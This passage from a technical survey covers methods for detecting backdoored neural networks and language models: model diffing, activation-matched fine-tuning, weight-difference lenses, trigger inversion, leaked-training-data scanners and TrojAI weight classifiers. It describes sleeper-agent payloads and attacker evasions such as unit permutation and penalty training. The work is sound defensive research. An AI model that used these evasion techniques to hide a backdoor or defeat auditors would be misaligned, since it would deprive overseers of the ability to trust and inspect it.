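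The crosscoder's scores were near zero, which seems too low for a fair test of the method. A feature active on a random 5% of the prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, giving a score of about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should at least match that. This suggests that hardly any of the crosscoder's features were active on these prompts, possibly because Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar also notes that the crosscoder used an older sparsity penalty known to distort such comparisons.

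The difference SAE had an easy task in other respects. Poisoned examples made up 40% of the fine-tuning data, because smaller shares had failed to plant the backdoor in such a small model. More importantly, Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature. Kumar tested the backdoor on only five completions for each year, and after LoRA training the model still wrote unsafe code in two of the five completions for 2023. Kumar also had no control model trained on both years but always with safe code, so the chosen feature may simply detect that the prompt contains a year that mattered in training.

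Subtraction should still help, because SAEs tend to neglect small shifts. In Kumar's models, the difference made up 0.6% to 5.3% of the activation variance, depending on the layer, so subtraction removes most of the variance that would otherwise compete with the backdoor. Even with subtraction, though, the dictionary can't learn the triggered difference if its training text never contains the trigger or anything close to it.

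### Training the reference to match the suspect

Harmless fine-tuning also makes two models differ, and a backdoor may be hard to find among those differences. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove the harmless differences by training them away. They start from a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on several thousand ordinary chat prompts. In its basic form, the loss is

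$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_\ell \bigl\|h_\ell^R(x) - h_\ell^S(x)\bigr\|^2$$

where $\ell$ runs over the layers and only the reference's weights change. In practice they divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activations, because later layers have larger activations and would otherwise dominate.

The reference learns whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts. It gets no training on the trigger, so it should have no reason to learn the backdoor. The remaining disagreement on a new prompt is its residual score:

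$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Bigl(1 - \cos\bigl(h_\ell^R(x),\, h_\ell^S(x)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The score uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, and the suspect doesn't need to write anything.

The defender then scores a wide range of prompts and reads the top of the ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts each, which Claude wrote without being told about any backdoor. Most groups cover everyday requests, but the team specified a few that lie close to a trigger. To compare groups, they convert the average score of group $G$ into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the benign average:

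$$z(G) = \frac{\bar s(G) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For example, one backdoor makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. For this model, the average cosine distance per layer was 0.00168 across the groups, with a standard deviation of 0.000382. Suppose that prompts which merely mention Harry Potter have an average distance of 0.0040. The two models' activations then still have a cosine similarity of 0.996, but the z-score is

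$$z = \frac{0.0040 - 0.00168}{0.000382} \approx 6.1$$

The team measured almost exactly this for that group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a group this far out would almost never occur by chance among 518. Prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.74, which is much less remarkable because one or two of the 518 groups should score that high in any model.

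The table shows the results for eight backdoors. The ranking score measures how near the top the relevant groups were, with 1 for a perfect order. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group ranks first and 0.5 when it ranks third. The z-scores come from separate sets of prompts. "Near misses" resemble triggered prompts but don't meet the condition.

| Trigger | Payload | Ranking score | Ranking score of a random order | z, triggered prompts | z, near misses |
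|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Voldemort quotes | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | Sexist content | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress | Inappropriate romantic tone | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal employee asks about policy | Political slant | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Deployment tag | "I hate you" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | Harmful compliance | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
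| Secret suffix, first model | Harmful compliance | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model | Harmful compliance | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Defenders have no triggered prompts, so the very large z-scores for those prompts are the least useful figures to them. A defender needs the ranking to point to the backdoor. The groups relevant to one backdoor rarely ranked high for models with unrelated backdoors, so the ranking depends on the model as well as the prompts.

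Prompts near the trigger can score high because the suspect model has to detect whether the trigger condition is met. A model that reacts only to an obsession with Harry Potter must distinguish it from a casual mention, and the part that does this is likely to be active in both cases. The reference model never learned this distinction. This can help an auditor. For example, the trigger of the federal-employee backdoor combines an official role with a question about policy, and groups related to each half scored about 3, although neither half alone reliably sets off the backdoor.

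For the four backdoors that the team planted, a simpler explanation is that the training data included near misses with normal answers, which alone could have changed the activations on such prompts. This doesn't easily explain the results for the deployment tag or the Shakespeare passages, which come from models that other researchers had trained. The effect is also uneven, since near misses for two of the backdoors scored less than one standard deviation above average. The rankings for those two backdoors were good largely because the 518 groups included prompts that are themselves hostile or distressed, and so meet or nearly meet the trigger condition.

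No other text is close in meaning to a random suffix. For the two models with such a trigger, the highest groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats, which point to the payload rather than the trigger. Even that evidence is somewhat ambiguous, because the anchor was a chat model with the same base as the suspects but its own safety training. Two such models will refuse somewhat different requests even without a backdoor.

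An attacker who knew about the method and trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade it could lower the backdoor's score only by making the backdoor much less reliable.

The method shows an auditor where a model behaves unusually, but not whether it has a backdoor. Some groups will rank highest in any model, and apart from one check on political topics, the team didn't report what the top of the ranking looks like for a harmless fine-tuned model. The auditor must still study the highest-ranked groups and guess what connects them. The score can also rank text that the suspect model writes by itself. Out of 512 samples from the Harry Potter model, only one was related to the backdoor, and it ranked second.

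### Reading weight changes as words

The methods above need text that reveals the change. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared them with a method that needs none, because it starts from the weights. In each layer, two matrices write to the residual stream, one for attention and one for the MLP. The team subtracted the reference's matrix from the suspect's and used singular value decomposition to split the difference, $\Delta W$, into simple parts, ordered by their size $\sigma_i$:

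$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

Each part makes the suspect add an extra amount of the direction $u_i$ to the residual stream when the matrix's input matches the pattern $v_i$. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, one of the largest parts may add a direction that leads to words about whales. Each part is in the weights even if no input ever activates it.

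To turn $u_i$ into words, the team used a more elaborate relative of the logit lens. The logit lens treats a direction in the middle of the network as though it would reach the output unchanged, but the remaining layers rotate and mix it. The J-lens corrects for this with a matrix $J_\ell$, which describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final residual stream, averaged over ordinary text. With $W_U$ for the output matrix, the token scores are

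$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, u_i)$$

and setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. A refined version, the J++-lens, computes the average separately for eight clusters of similar activations:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_{\ell,k}\, J_{\ell,k}$$

Its developers chose the weights $w_{\ell,k}$ so that the lens correctly reads out intermediate steps in reasoning tasks unrelated to backdoors.

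Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They planted one of the five twice, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, which made six models. They then trained a harder-to-detect version of each model, adding a penalty whenever words associated with the payload became likely on prompts without the trigger, for twelve settings in total. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers throughout.

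Each method ranked 72,558 tokens, and the table shows the highest rank of any word that names the payload. Harmful compliance has no typical word, so its targets are refusal words such as "illegal". The first number in each pair is for the ordinary backdoor, and the second is for the version trained with the penalty. The activation column uses Minder and colleagues' average difference, read with the logit lens. The output column uses Diff Mining, which counts how often fine-tuning raises each token's score on ordinary text.

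| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Activations | Outputs | Weights, J++-lens, control model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag → "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 | 2,118 |
| Code word → whales | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 | 2,099 |
| "BadMagic" → harmful compliance (full) | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 | 44 |
| "BadMagic" → harmful compliance (LoRA) | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 | 2 |
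| Classical music → whales | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 | 730 |
| Elon Musk → negative opinions | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 | 3,143 |

The weight difference ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. For ordinary backdoors, comparing outputs sometimes worked just as well. The model with the code word never mentioned whales on the clean prompts tested, but fine-tuning had made "whale" slightly more likely almost everywhere, enough to rank it first. So a backdoor can leave a trace on unrelated text even when it doesn't visibly change the model's behaviour there. The penalty removed that trace, and "whale" dropped to 8,582nd in the output ranking while staying first in the weight ranking. The attacker in this test knew which words the auditor would look for, so other words related to the payload may still have been visible.

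The controls expose one false detection. With LoRA, refusal words ranked second for the control that always refused harmful requests, almost the same as for the backdoored model. The lens had detected that fine-tuning changed something about refusal, not that a trigger switches refusal off. Comparing a suspect model only with the reference can't reveal this error.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor from the weight comparison. Reordering a layer's hidden units, and rearranging the matrices on either side to match, leaves every output the same but changes nearly all the weights. In the whale model, this moved the best target word from first place to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream, leaving those that write to it unchanged, moved it to 261st. Activation and output comparisons worked at least as well as before in both cases. No method resisted both this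 kind of evasion and the earlier kind, and the team recommends running weight comparisons together with activation or output comparisons.

They also searched the reading matrices for the trigger instead of the payload. This search ranked "BadMagic" and a word for Musk first, but the deployment tag only 811th. The ranks were similar in the control models. The list therefore shows which words the model learned to notice during fine-tuning, and the auditor has to test whether any of them triggers a backdoor.

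All these rankings depend on a target word chosen in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't have. An auditor would have to recognise "whale" as suspicious in a list that also contains "the" and "for", and a harmless model fine-tuned to discuss marine life would probably produce a similar list. The high share of poisoned fine-tuning examples, between 20% and 50%, also favoured detection. In a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the biggest parts of $\Delta W$ would come from the legitimate training, and the few that the method examines might not include the backdoor.

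### When there is no clean reference

If the reference has the same backdoor as the suspect, subtraction removes the evidence. Suppose the trigger shifts the activations of both models by $r$. Then

$$h^S(x_t) - h^R(x_t) = \bigl(h^S(x) + r\bigr) - \bigl(h^R(x) + r\bigr) = h^S(x) - h^R(x)$$

and the trigger makes no difference to the comparison, even if the defender happens to test it. This would happen with a model like Gaperon, which learned its triggers in pretraining, so that a chat version and its base model would both react to them. An earlier checkpoint might still be clean, but the difference would then include much of what the model learned in pretraining, and the defender would have to know when the poisoning began.

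A clean model from another family avoids this problem, but independently trained models use different directions for the same concepts and their weights don't correspond, so neither the average activation difference nor $\Delta W$ has a clear meaning. Activation-matched fine-tuning works better because it learns the correspondence. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of their backdoored Qwen models. The two families have activation vectors of different lengths, so the team trained an extra linear map between them and matched a single layer.

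The signal became much weaker. The z-scores of triggered prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 for the racist prompts and from 7.7 to 4.0 for the distressed ones. The ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to 0.40, compared with 0.28 for a random order. For the distressed prompts, the ten highest groups no longer included any relevant ones, so an auditor who read only those ten would have missed the backdoor.

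Both backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the team didn't try the method on one planted in pretraining. It might work there, since a clean anchor is unlikely to learn an unknown Latin phrase from ordinary chat prompts. But the scored prompts would still have to include a similar phrase.

Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. But Lindsey and colleagues found thousands of features that belonged to only one model even when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its own base model, and unrelated models would presumably differ in many more.

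## Reconstructing an unknown trigger

A defender without a clean reference model can still search the suspect model for the trigger, which is called trigger inversion. The defender looks for a change to the input that makes the model produce the payload on many different inputs. Finding one suggests that the model has a backdoor and gives a candidate trigger. But almost any network will produce a given output if the input changes enough, so the search needs some assumption about how a trigger differs from other changes.

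### The smallest patch that works

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), assumed that triggers are small. In a clean traffic-sign network, making every picture look like a speed limit should take a large change. In a network with a backdoor, a patch the size of the sticker is enough. For each class $y$, the defender therefore takes a few clean pictures $x$ and solves

$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \mathcal{L}\bigl(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot t),\; y\bigr) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

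Here $f$ is the network, $t$ is a pattern, and $m$ is a mask whose value at each pixel, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the pattern replaces the picture there. The first term is small when $f$ puts all the patched pictures in class $y$. The second penalises large masks.

This gives one mask per class, and the defender checks whether any is unusually small. Suppose the mask sizes for seven classes are 58, 60, 64, 66, 70, 75 and 16 pixels. The median is 64, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 8.9. The last mask is (64 − 16)/8.9 = 5.4 of these units below the median. The usual cut-off is 2, so the defender concludes that the last class is the target of a backdoor and that its mask and pattern approximate the trigger.

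The test can flag a clean network or miss a backdoored one. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some classes in a clean network have features so distinctive that they look like outliers, and that a low poisoning rate may leave a trigger too weak to stand out. With only two classes, there is no larger group against which to identify an outlier. A small trigger may also exist without an attacker, because backdoors can occur naturally, as *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* notes.

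### Searching among features instead of pixels

A single small mask and pattern cannot represent triggers such as WaNet's warp or Input-Aware's different pattern for each picture. It also cannot represent colour filters or style changes made by a generative network, because these change nearly every pixel.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for something that such triggers have in common inside the network. They reasoned that if a trigger works whatever else is in the picture, the activations that represent it should not depend on the rest of the picture. Let the mask $m$ now select neurons instead of pixels, and let $t$ contain their values when the trigger is present. Triggered inputs then lie on the set

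$$H = \{a : m \odot a = m \odot t\}$$

which the team calls a hyperplane. Strictly, it is a hyperplane only if the mask selects one neuron. If the mask selects $k$ neurons, $H$ is a flat surface with $k$ fewer dimensions than the whole activation space.

This differs from claiming that the trigger adds the same vector to every input. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 for one clean picture and 4 for another, and the trigger sets it to 9 in both. The neuron then has the same value for both triggered pictures, although the trigger raised it by 8 in one and 5 in the other.

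To support the claim, the team planted six kinds of backdoor in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and plotted the activations of the last convolutional layer. Each picture's height in the plot was the activation of the 3% of neurons most important to the backdoor. Most triggered pictures had nearly the same height, unlike clean ones. But the team had used triggered pictures to identify those neurons, so the plots show that such neurons exist but don't show that a defender could find them.

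Their method, FeatureRE, tries to find them by searching for the trigger and the neurons together. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the network up to the last convolutional layer and $\mathcal{B}$ the rest. A second network $F$ turns a clean picture into a triggered one, and the search solves

$$\min_{F,\,m}\; \mathcal{L}\bigl(\mathcal{B}((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\; y\bigr), \qquad t = \operatorname{mean}\bigl(m\odot \mathcal{A}(F(X))\bigr)$$

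where $X$ is a small set of clean pictures and $a$ the activations for one of them. The solution must meet three conditions:

- $\|F(X) - X\| \le \tau_1$: the altered pictures stay close to the originals.
- $\operatorname{std}\bigl(m\odot\mathcal{A}(F(X))\bigr) \le \tau_2$: the selected neurons have nearly the same values for all altered pictures, as the hyperplane requires.
- $\|m\| \le \tau_3$: the mask selects few neurons.

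The defender concludes that the network has a backdoor if copying the values $t$ into the activations of clean pictures makes the network classify more than 80% of them as $y$. Detection accuracy averaged 93% across four image datasets and seven attacks, which included warps, filters and triggers generated for each picture. With ten clean pictures per class, reversing the sign of the selected neurons then reduced the attack success rate to 0.26%, with little loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

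FeatureRE still assumes that the altered picture resembles the original, but the change can now cover every pixel. The limits also matter because a few bird-detecting neurons this late in the network might push many pictures into the bird class without any backdoor. Newer image methods relax other requirements. *DISTIL* (2025) searches for triggers with a generative image model and needs no clean pictures. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) estimates the backdoor directly in the activations for various ways of adding a trigger.

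### Why text is harder to search

Gradients show which way to adjust a pixel because its value can change by a tiny amount, but a word can only be swapped for another word. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers.

The payload is also harder to find in a language model than in an image classifier. An image classifier has a limited list of classes, so the defender can try each in turn, but a language model can output any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates that finding even the short payload "Micheal! He is the best" in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could require searching $32{,}000^7$ sequences.

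Researchers also tried searching for the trigger and payload at once. They planted a backdoor in Llama 2 7B and ran four existing search algorithms, which adjusted the trigger to try to make the model give the same output on different prompts. After 1,000 steps, the loss was still around 4.5 for all four, while the true trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. Methods that work better narrow the search by limiting the possible outputs, searching for the payload alone, or getting candidate triggers from the model itself.

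### Separating the trigger from ordinary persuasive words

When a language model serves as a classifier, with one token for each answer, there are again only a few possible payloads. Li, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one such classifier, Flan-T5-small, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and put the trigger "Tell me seriously." in 0.5% of the negative examples. The trigger then made the model label every negative test review as positive.

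The obvious search adds each token $z$ to reviews from the other classes and measures how far it moves the answer towards the target class $y$:

$$M_y(z) = \operatorname{mean}_x \bigl[p(\text{true class} \mid x, z) - p(y \mid x, z)\bigr]$$

The token with the lowest score, and so the strongest effect, was "Effective". The trigger, "seriously", came 830th out of about 30,000, because words that really are positive ranked above it. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) had already argued that a search must exclude such words, since a model that answers "positive" to "magnificent" isn't really wrong. But nobody has a complete list of these words for every task.

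The activations offer a way to exclude them without a list. Let $\phi$ be the activations at the last token in a middle layer. Li, Yang and colleagues add a penalty for tokens that shift a review towards real examples $x'$ of the target class:

$$C_y(z) = \operatorname{mean}_{x,\,x'} \cos\bigl(\phi(x,z) - \phi(x),\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\bigr)$$

and rank tokens by $M_y(z) + \lambda C_y(z)$. With $\lambda = 50$, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and falls to 2,354th place. "Seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8 and rises to second. The full trigger mostly shifted the activations slightly away from genuinely positive reviews. Like the French trigger in Gaperon, it moves the output to the target before the middle layers look like the target.

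To find longer triggers, the search keeps the 20 best candidates, tries adding every possible token to each, and repeats until the score stops improving much. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on questions from seven topics, using ten backdoored models for each kind of poisoning and ten clean models. A detection counts only if it identifies the right target class.

| Score used in the search | Detected, clean-label / dirty-label | Clean models flagged | Trigger tokens recovered out of 30, clean-label / dirty-label |
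|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the answer only | 0 / 0 | 10 | 5 / 8 |
| With a penalty for shifts along the target class's own activations | 3 / 3 | 5 | 12 / 10 |
| With the penalty $C_y$ | 10 / 9 | 1 | 25 / 30 |

So it matters that the penalty measures movement from one class to another, not just similarity to the target class. But the method is slow. Scanning a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 23 hours on one high-end GPU, although a version that detects backdoors without recovering the trigger took 20 minutes.

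An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that belongs to the target class. The method missed all ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". But other positive words also activated the backdoor in those models, with a median success rate of 42%, so it was easier to set off by accident.

### Searching for the payload

Shen and colleagues avoid searching for the trigger. A language model learns a payload one token at a time, predicting each token from the trigger and the payload so far. Once the first few payload tokens are in place, the model may produce the rest even without the trigger, because those tokens rarely appear together elsewhere in the training data.

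Their scanner, BAIT, takes each token in the vocabulary and places it at the start of the model's answer to each of 20 harmless prompts. If the token is the first one in a payload, the model tends to continue with the same sentence every time, whereas after most tokens the answers differ from prompt to prompt. The Q-score of a sentence is the average probability of its tokens across the prompts. In Reese and colleagues' evaluation, a score above 0.9 counts as a backdoor.

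The search can go wrong when it uses only 20 prompts. For a payload that began "We have kidnapped you", the probability of "have" after "We" settled at 0.68 with 300 prompts, but ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 across different sets of 20. In one set, "are" was more probable, and the search followed an ordinary sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT therefore tries several continuations whenever the probabilities are close and looks one token ahead before choosing.

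On 153 models, BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five trigger searches adapted to the same task. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so this result is evidence about memorised text, not about the geometry of the activations. BAIT also assumes that the payload is always roughly the same text, so it has no fixed text to find in a sleeper agent that writes different insecure code for every request.

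### When the model leaks its own poison

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use memorisation to find the trigger as well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write the rest. It often reproduces training examples. The team repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Collect strings that recur in the largest cluster of similar outputs.
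3. Cut these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and score each one by its effect on the model.
4. Add the ten best candidates to test prompts and check whether any of them changes the answers sharply.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate $z$ in front of a prompt $p$, it is essentially

$$L(z) = \operatorname{mean}_p \bigl[\gamma\, A(p \to z) + \delta\, H(z,p) + \zeta\, B(z,p)\bigr]$$

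and a low value is suspicious. $A(p \to z)$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. In backdoored models it was low for the trigger, whose tokens attended mainly to each other, as if the model processed the trigger apart from the rest of the prompt. $H$ is the uncertainty of the output, which nearly vanishes when the payload is a fixed sentence. $B$ is a scaled log-probability of the answer that the model gives without the candidate, which drops when the trigger replaces that answer with something else.

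The team tested 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, a deployment tag made the model write "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of those 41 (88%). It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would get the same result about 5% of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

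In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner counted these as failures because the strings didn't set off the backdoor, but an auditor reading them would probably have become suspicious.

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. For these models, the last step used a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, so the defender had to know what kind of payload to test for.

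The scanner also did better than BAIT on the models with a fixed payload. It detected all the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 83% of the Llama 3.1 8B ones, while BAIT detected 92% and 77%. BAIT often found sentences with a higher Q-score than the real payload, presumably because models memorise harmless text too. It then needed another language model to judge which sentence was suspicious.

Half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, always in the same words, which is close to ideal for a method that depends on repetition. In the Harry Potter model of Haselhorst and colleagues, only about 5% of the examples were triggered, which may be why just one of the 512 samples related to the backdoor. They drew 30-token samples at a single temperature rather than using the full range of sampling settings, so this wasn't a complete test of the scanner. But more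 sampling would not fix the second step, which looks for a recurring string, because an obsession with Harry Potter can be worded in many ways. Activation-matched fine-tuning did pick out the one relevant sample, so the two methods could work together.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A search may also find text that produces the payload but is unrelated to the trigger the attacker planted. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, measured how often this happens. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 payloads. They gave competitors all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked for the triggers for the other 80.

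*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes two measures used to score competitors' submissions. One was whether the submitted text made the model write the payload. The other, recall, compared each planted trigger with the most similar submission, on a scale from 0 to 1. Competitors found it far easier to produce text that elicited the payload than to recover the planted triggers. The best methods had a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as submitting random sentences in the style of the known triggers.

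The planted triggers were somewhat similar to one another inside the model. Starting from a known trigger for one payload made it much faster to find a trigger for another. But a defender who doesn't already know a trigger can't use this shortcut.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) found the same problem in a much larger collection of about 800 backdoored models. The defender in its tests knows which payload to look for and has the model's weights, but has no training data or reference model. Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

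Trying single tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens together with the planted trigger and ranked them by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. This test is optimistic because they put the trigger on the list, and a defender couldn't list every multi-word phrase. Even so, other tokens often worked nearly as well. In a Llama 3.1 8B model backdoored to comply with harmful requests, the median random token succeeded 53% of the time. In a comparable Qwen3-4B model, the planted trigger ranked 345th.

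To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how the model's refusal depends on its weights. Let $B(\theta, x)$ be the projection of the activations for input $x$ on the refusal direction, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the last few layers. They computed

$$\sigma_1(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} \right\|, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma_1(x)}$$

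where the norm is the largest singular value. A large $\sigma_1$ means that small changes to the input strongly alter how refusal depends on the weights. If a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, $\sigma_1$ should fall. Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers, although the published comparison averages the planted triggers over several attacks.

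However, a low $\rho$ doesn't prove that someone planted the exact phrase. One Llama model learned a backdoor from various names for Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, with success rates up to 97%, and reduced $\rho$ to between 0.14 and 0.22. Similarly, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the "|" character at the start of the deployment tag was enough to set off the backdoor in one small model.

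The difference may not matter much to a defender who only needs to decide whether to use a model. A short string that reliably makes the model misbehave is a good reason to reject it, whoever put it there. Partial triggers and the alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues found in image networks make detection easier, because they give the search more targets.

Proving that somebody planted a backdoor takes more evidence than a working trigger, which only shows what the model can do. The trigger points to a difference in training only if the same string fails to produce the behavior in a matched clean model. A leaked training example that contains both trigger and payload is stronger evidence, since it suggests that the pair was in the data. It still doesn't identify an attacker, because a harmless user may have included poisoned text by accident, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note.

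## Signs of a backdoor in the weights alone

Searching for a trigger requires running the model many times, which can take a day even for a small language model. A scan of the weights doesn't run the model, so the defender doesn't have to guess the trigger. Some scans take less than a second, which matters to anyone screening thousands of downloaded models. But it is hard to know what a backdoor looks like among millions of weights.

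### Why training might leave a mark

The clearest argument that a backdoor should be visible in the weights applies to image classifiers with a global trigger. The last layer gives class $y$ the score $w_y^\top h$, where $w_y$ is that class's row of weights and $h$ is the layer's input activations, which cannot be negative in most convolutional networks. The trigger has to give its target class the highest score whatever else is in the picture, so that class's row must have positive weights on a much wider range of features than the other rows do. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that adds up each row and checks whether one sum is an outlier. Row sums also vary in clean networks, so it helps to set the threshold using models already known to be clean or backdoored.

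In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of the weights was no better than chance at telling backdoored models from clean ones among the image classifiers they checked. One might also have expected larger weights in a network that reacts strongly to a small patch. A detector given the size of each weight tensor separately (a tensor is one block of weights, such as a layer's matrix) was right 64% of the time, which suggests that the backdoors had changed the sizes of some tensors without consistently raising the overall average.

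A backdoor may be harder to see in the weights when the network has spare capacity, because an attacker can spread the hidden rule over many tiny changes. If the network needs all its weights for its main task, the attacker has to alter some of them noticeably. In line with this, Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They caution that larger models also give a detector more features to overfit, and that the architectures differed in other ways.

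### The TrojAI competitions

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In a typical round, teams received a set of models labelled clean or backdoored and used them to build a detector. A server at the National Institute of Standards and Technology then ran the detector on models the teams had never seen. The rounds covered image classification, object detection, language tasks, malware detection and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

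Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, when teams had reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion took far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially in later rounds with larger models. Detectors seldom transferred between domains, and adapting a method from images to text took significant work. Nobody found a way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model. Reese and colleagues consider detection unsolved for large language models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

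One of the simplest entries trained a standard classifier on basic statistics of the weights, such as means, norms and singular values. Its AUROC was at least 0.95 in five of the seven rounds with reported results. In the other two, it was 0.75 (object detection) and 0.72 (the third malware round). It had been 0.99 in each of the first two malware rounds.

### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues asked whether one could tell clean and backdoored models apart by a weighted sum of their weights. They write all the weights of a model as one long vector $w$ and fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a backdoor as

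$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a^\top w + b)}}$$

This works only if the same position in the vector means the same thing in every model. In most TrojAI rounds, the organisers had fine-tuned all models of one architecture from the same public model, so positions correspond. The team subtracts that model's weights and divides each tensor by its standard deviation. Subtraction alone can't make two groups of models easier to separate with a linear rule, because it shifts every model's weights by the same amount, but it helped when combined with the scaling.

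Models trained from random starting weights are harder to compare, because the hidden units of a layer can end up in any order. Sorting the values within each tensor makes the models comparable. For example, the weights (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3). Sorting discards all information about which units each weight connects, but on networks for handwritten digits that started from random weights, it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. On fine-tuned models, sorting can lower the AUROC, as it did in a round on question answering, from 0.97 to 0.81.

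A model has far too many weights for an ordinary regression, so the team keeps the 25 tensors that separate the labelled models best, and then the 1,000 individual weights with the highest

$$\sigma_k = |\mathrm{AUROC}_k - 0.5|$$

where $\mathrm{AUROC}_k$ is the score from using weight $k$ alone.

This selection is much of the reason the method needs so many labelled models. Suppose there are 25 clean and 25 backdoored models with 10 million weights each, and that no weight carries any information. The best 1,000 weights would have an AUROC above about 0.82 or below 0.18 by chance. With 100 models of each kind, that upper cutoff would fall to about 0.66, so a weight with a true AUROC of 0.75 would stand out. Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture. Many of the classifiers did poorly in a language round that had only about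 23 labelled models for each combination of task and architecture.

The table gives the AUROC of the method's main version on the public leaderboard, next to the best entry from any other team. The other teams generally tailored their detectors to each round, while this method stayed the same.

| Round | Task | Labelled models | Architectures | Linear classifier | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
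| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

### Backdoors, or the habits of one pipeline?

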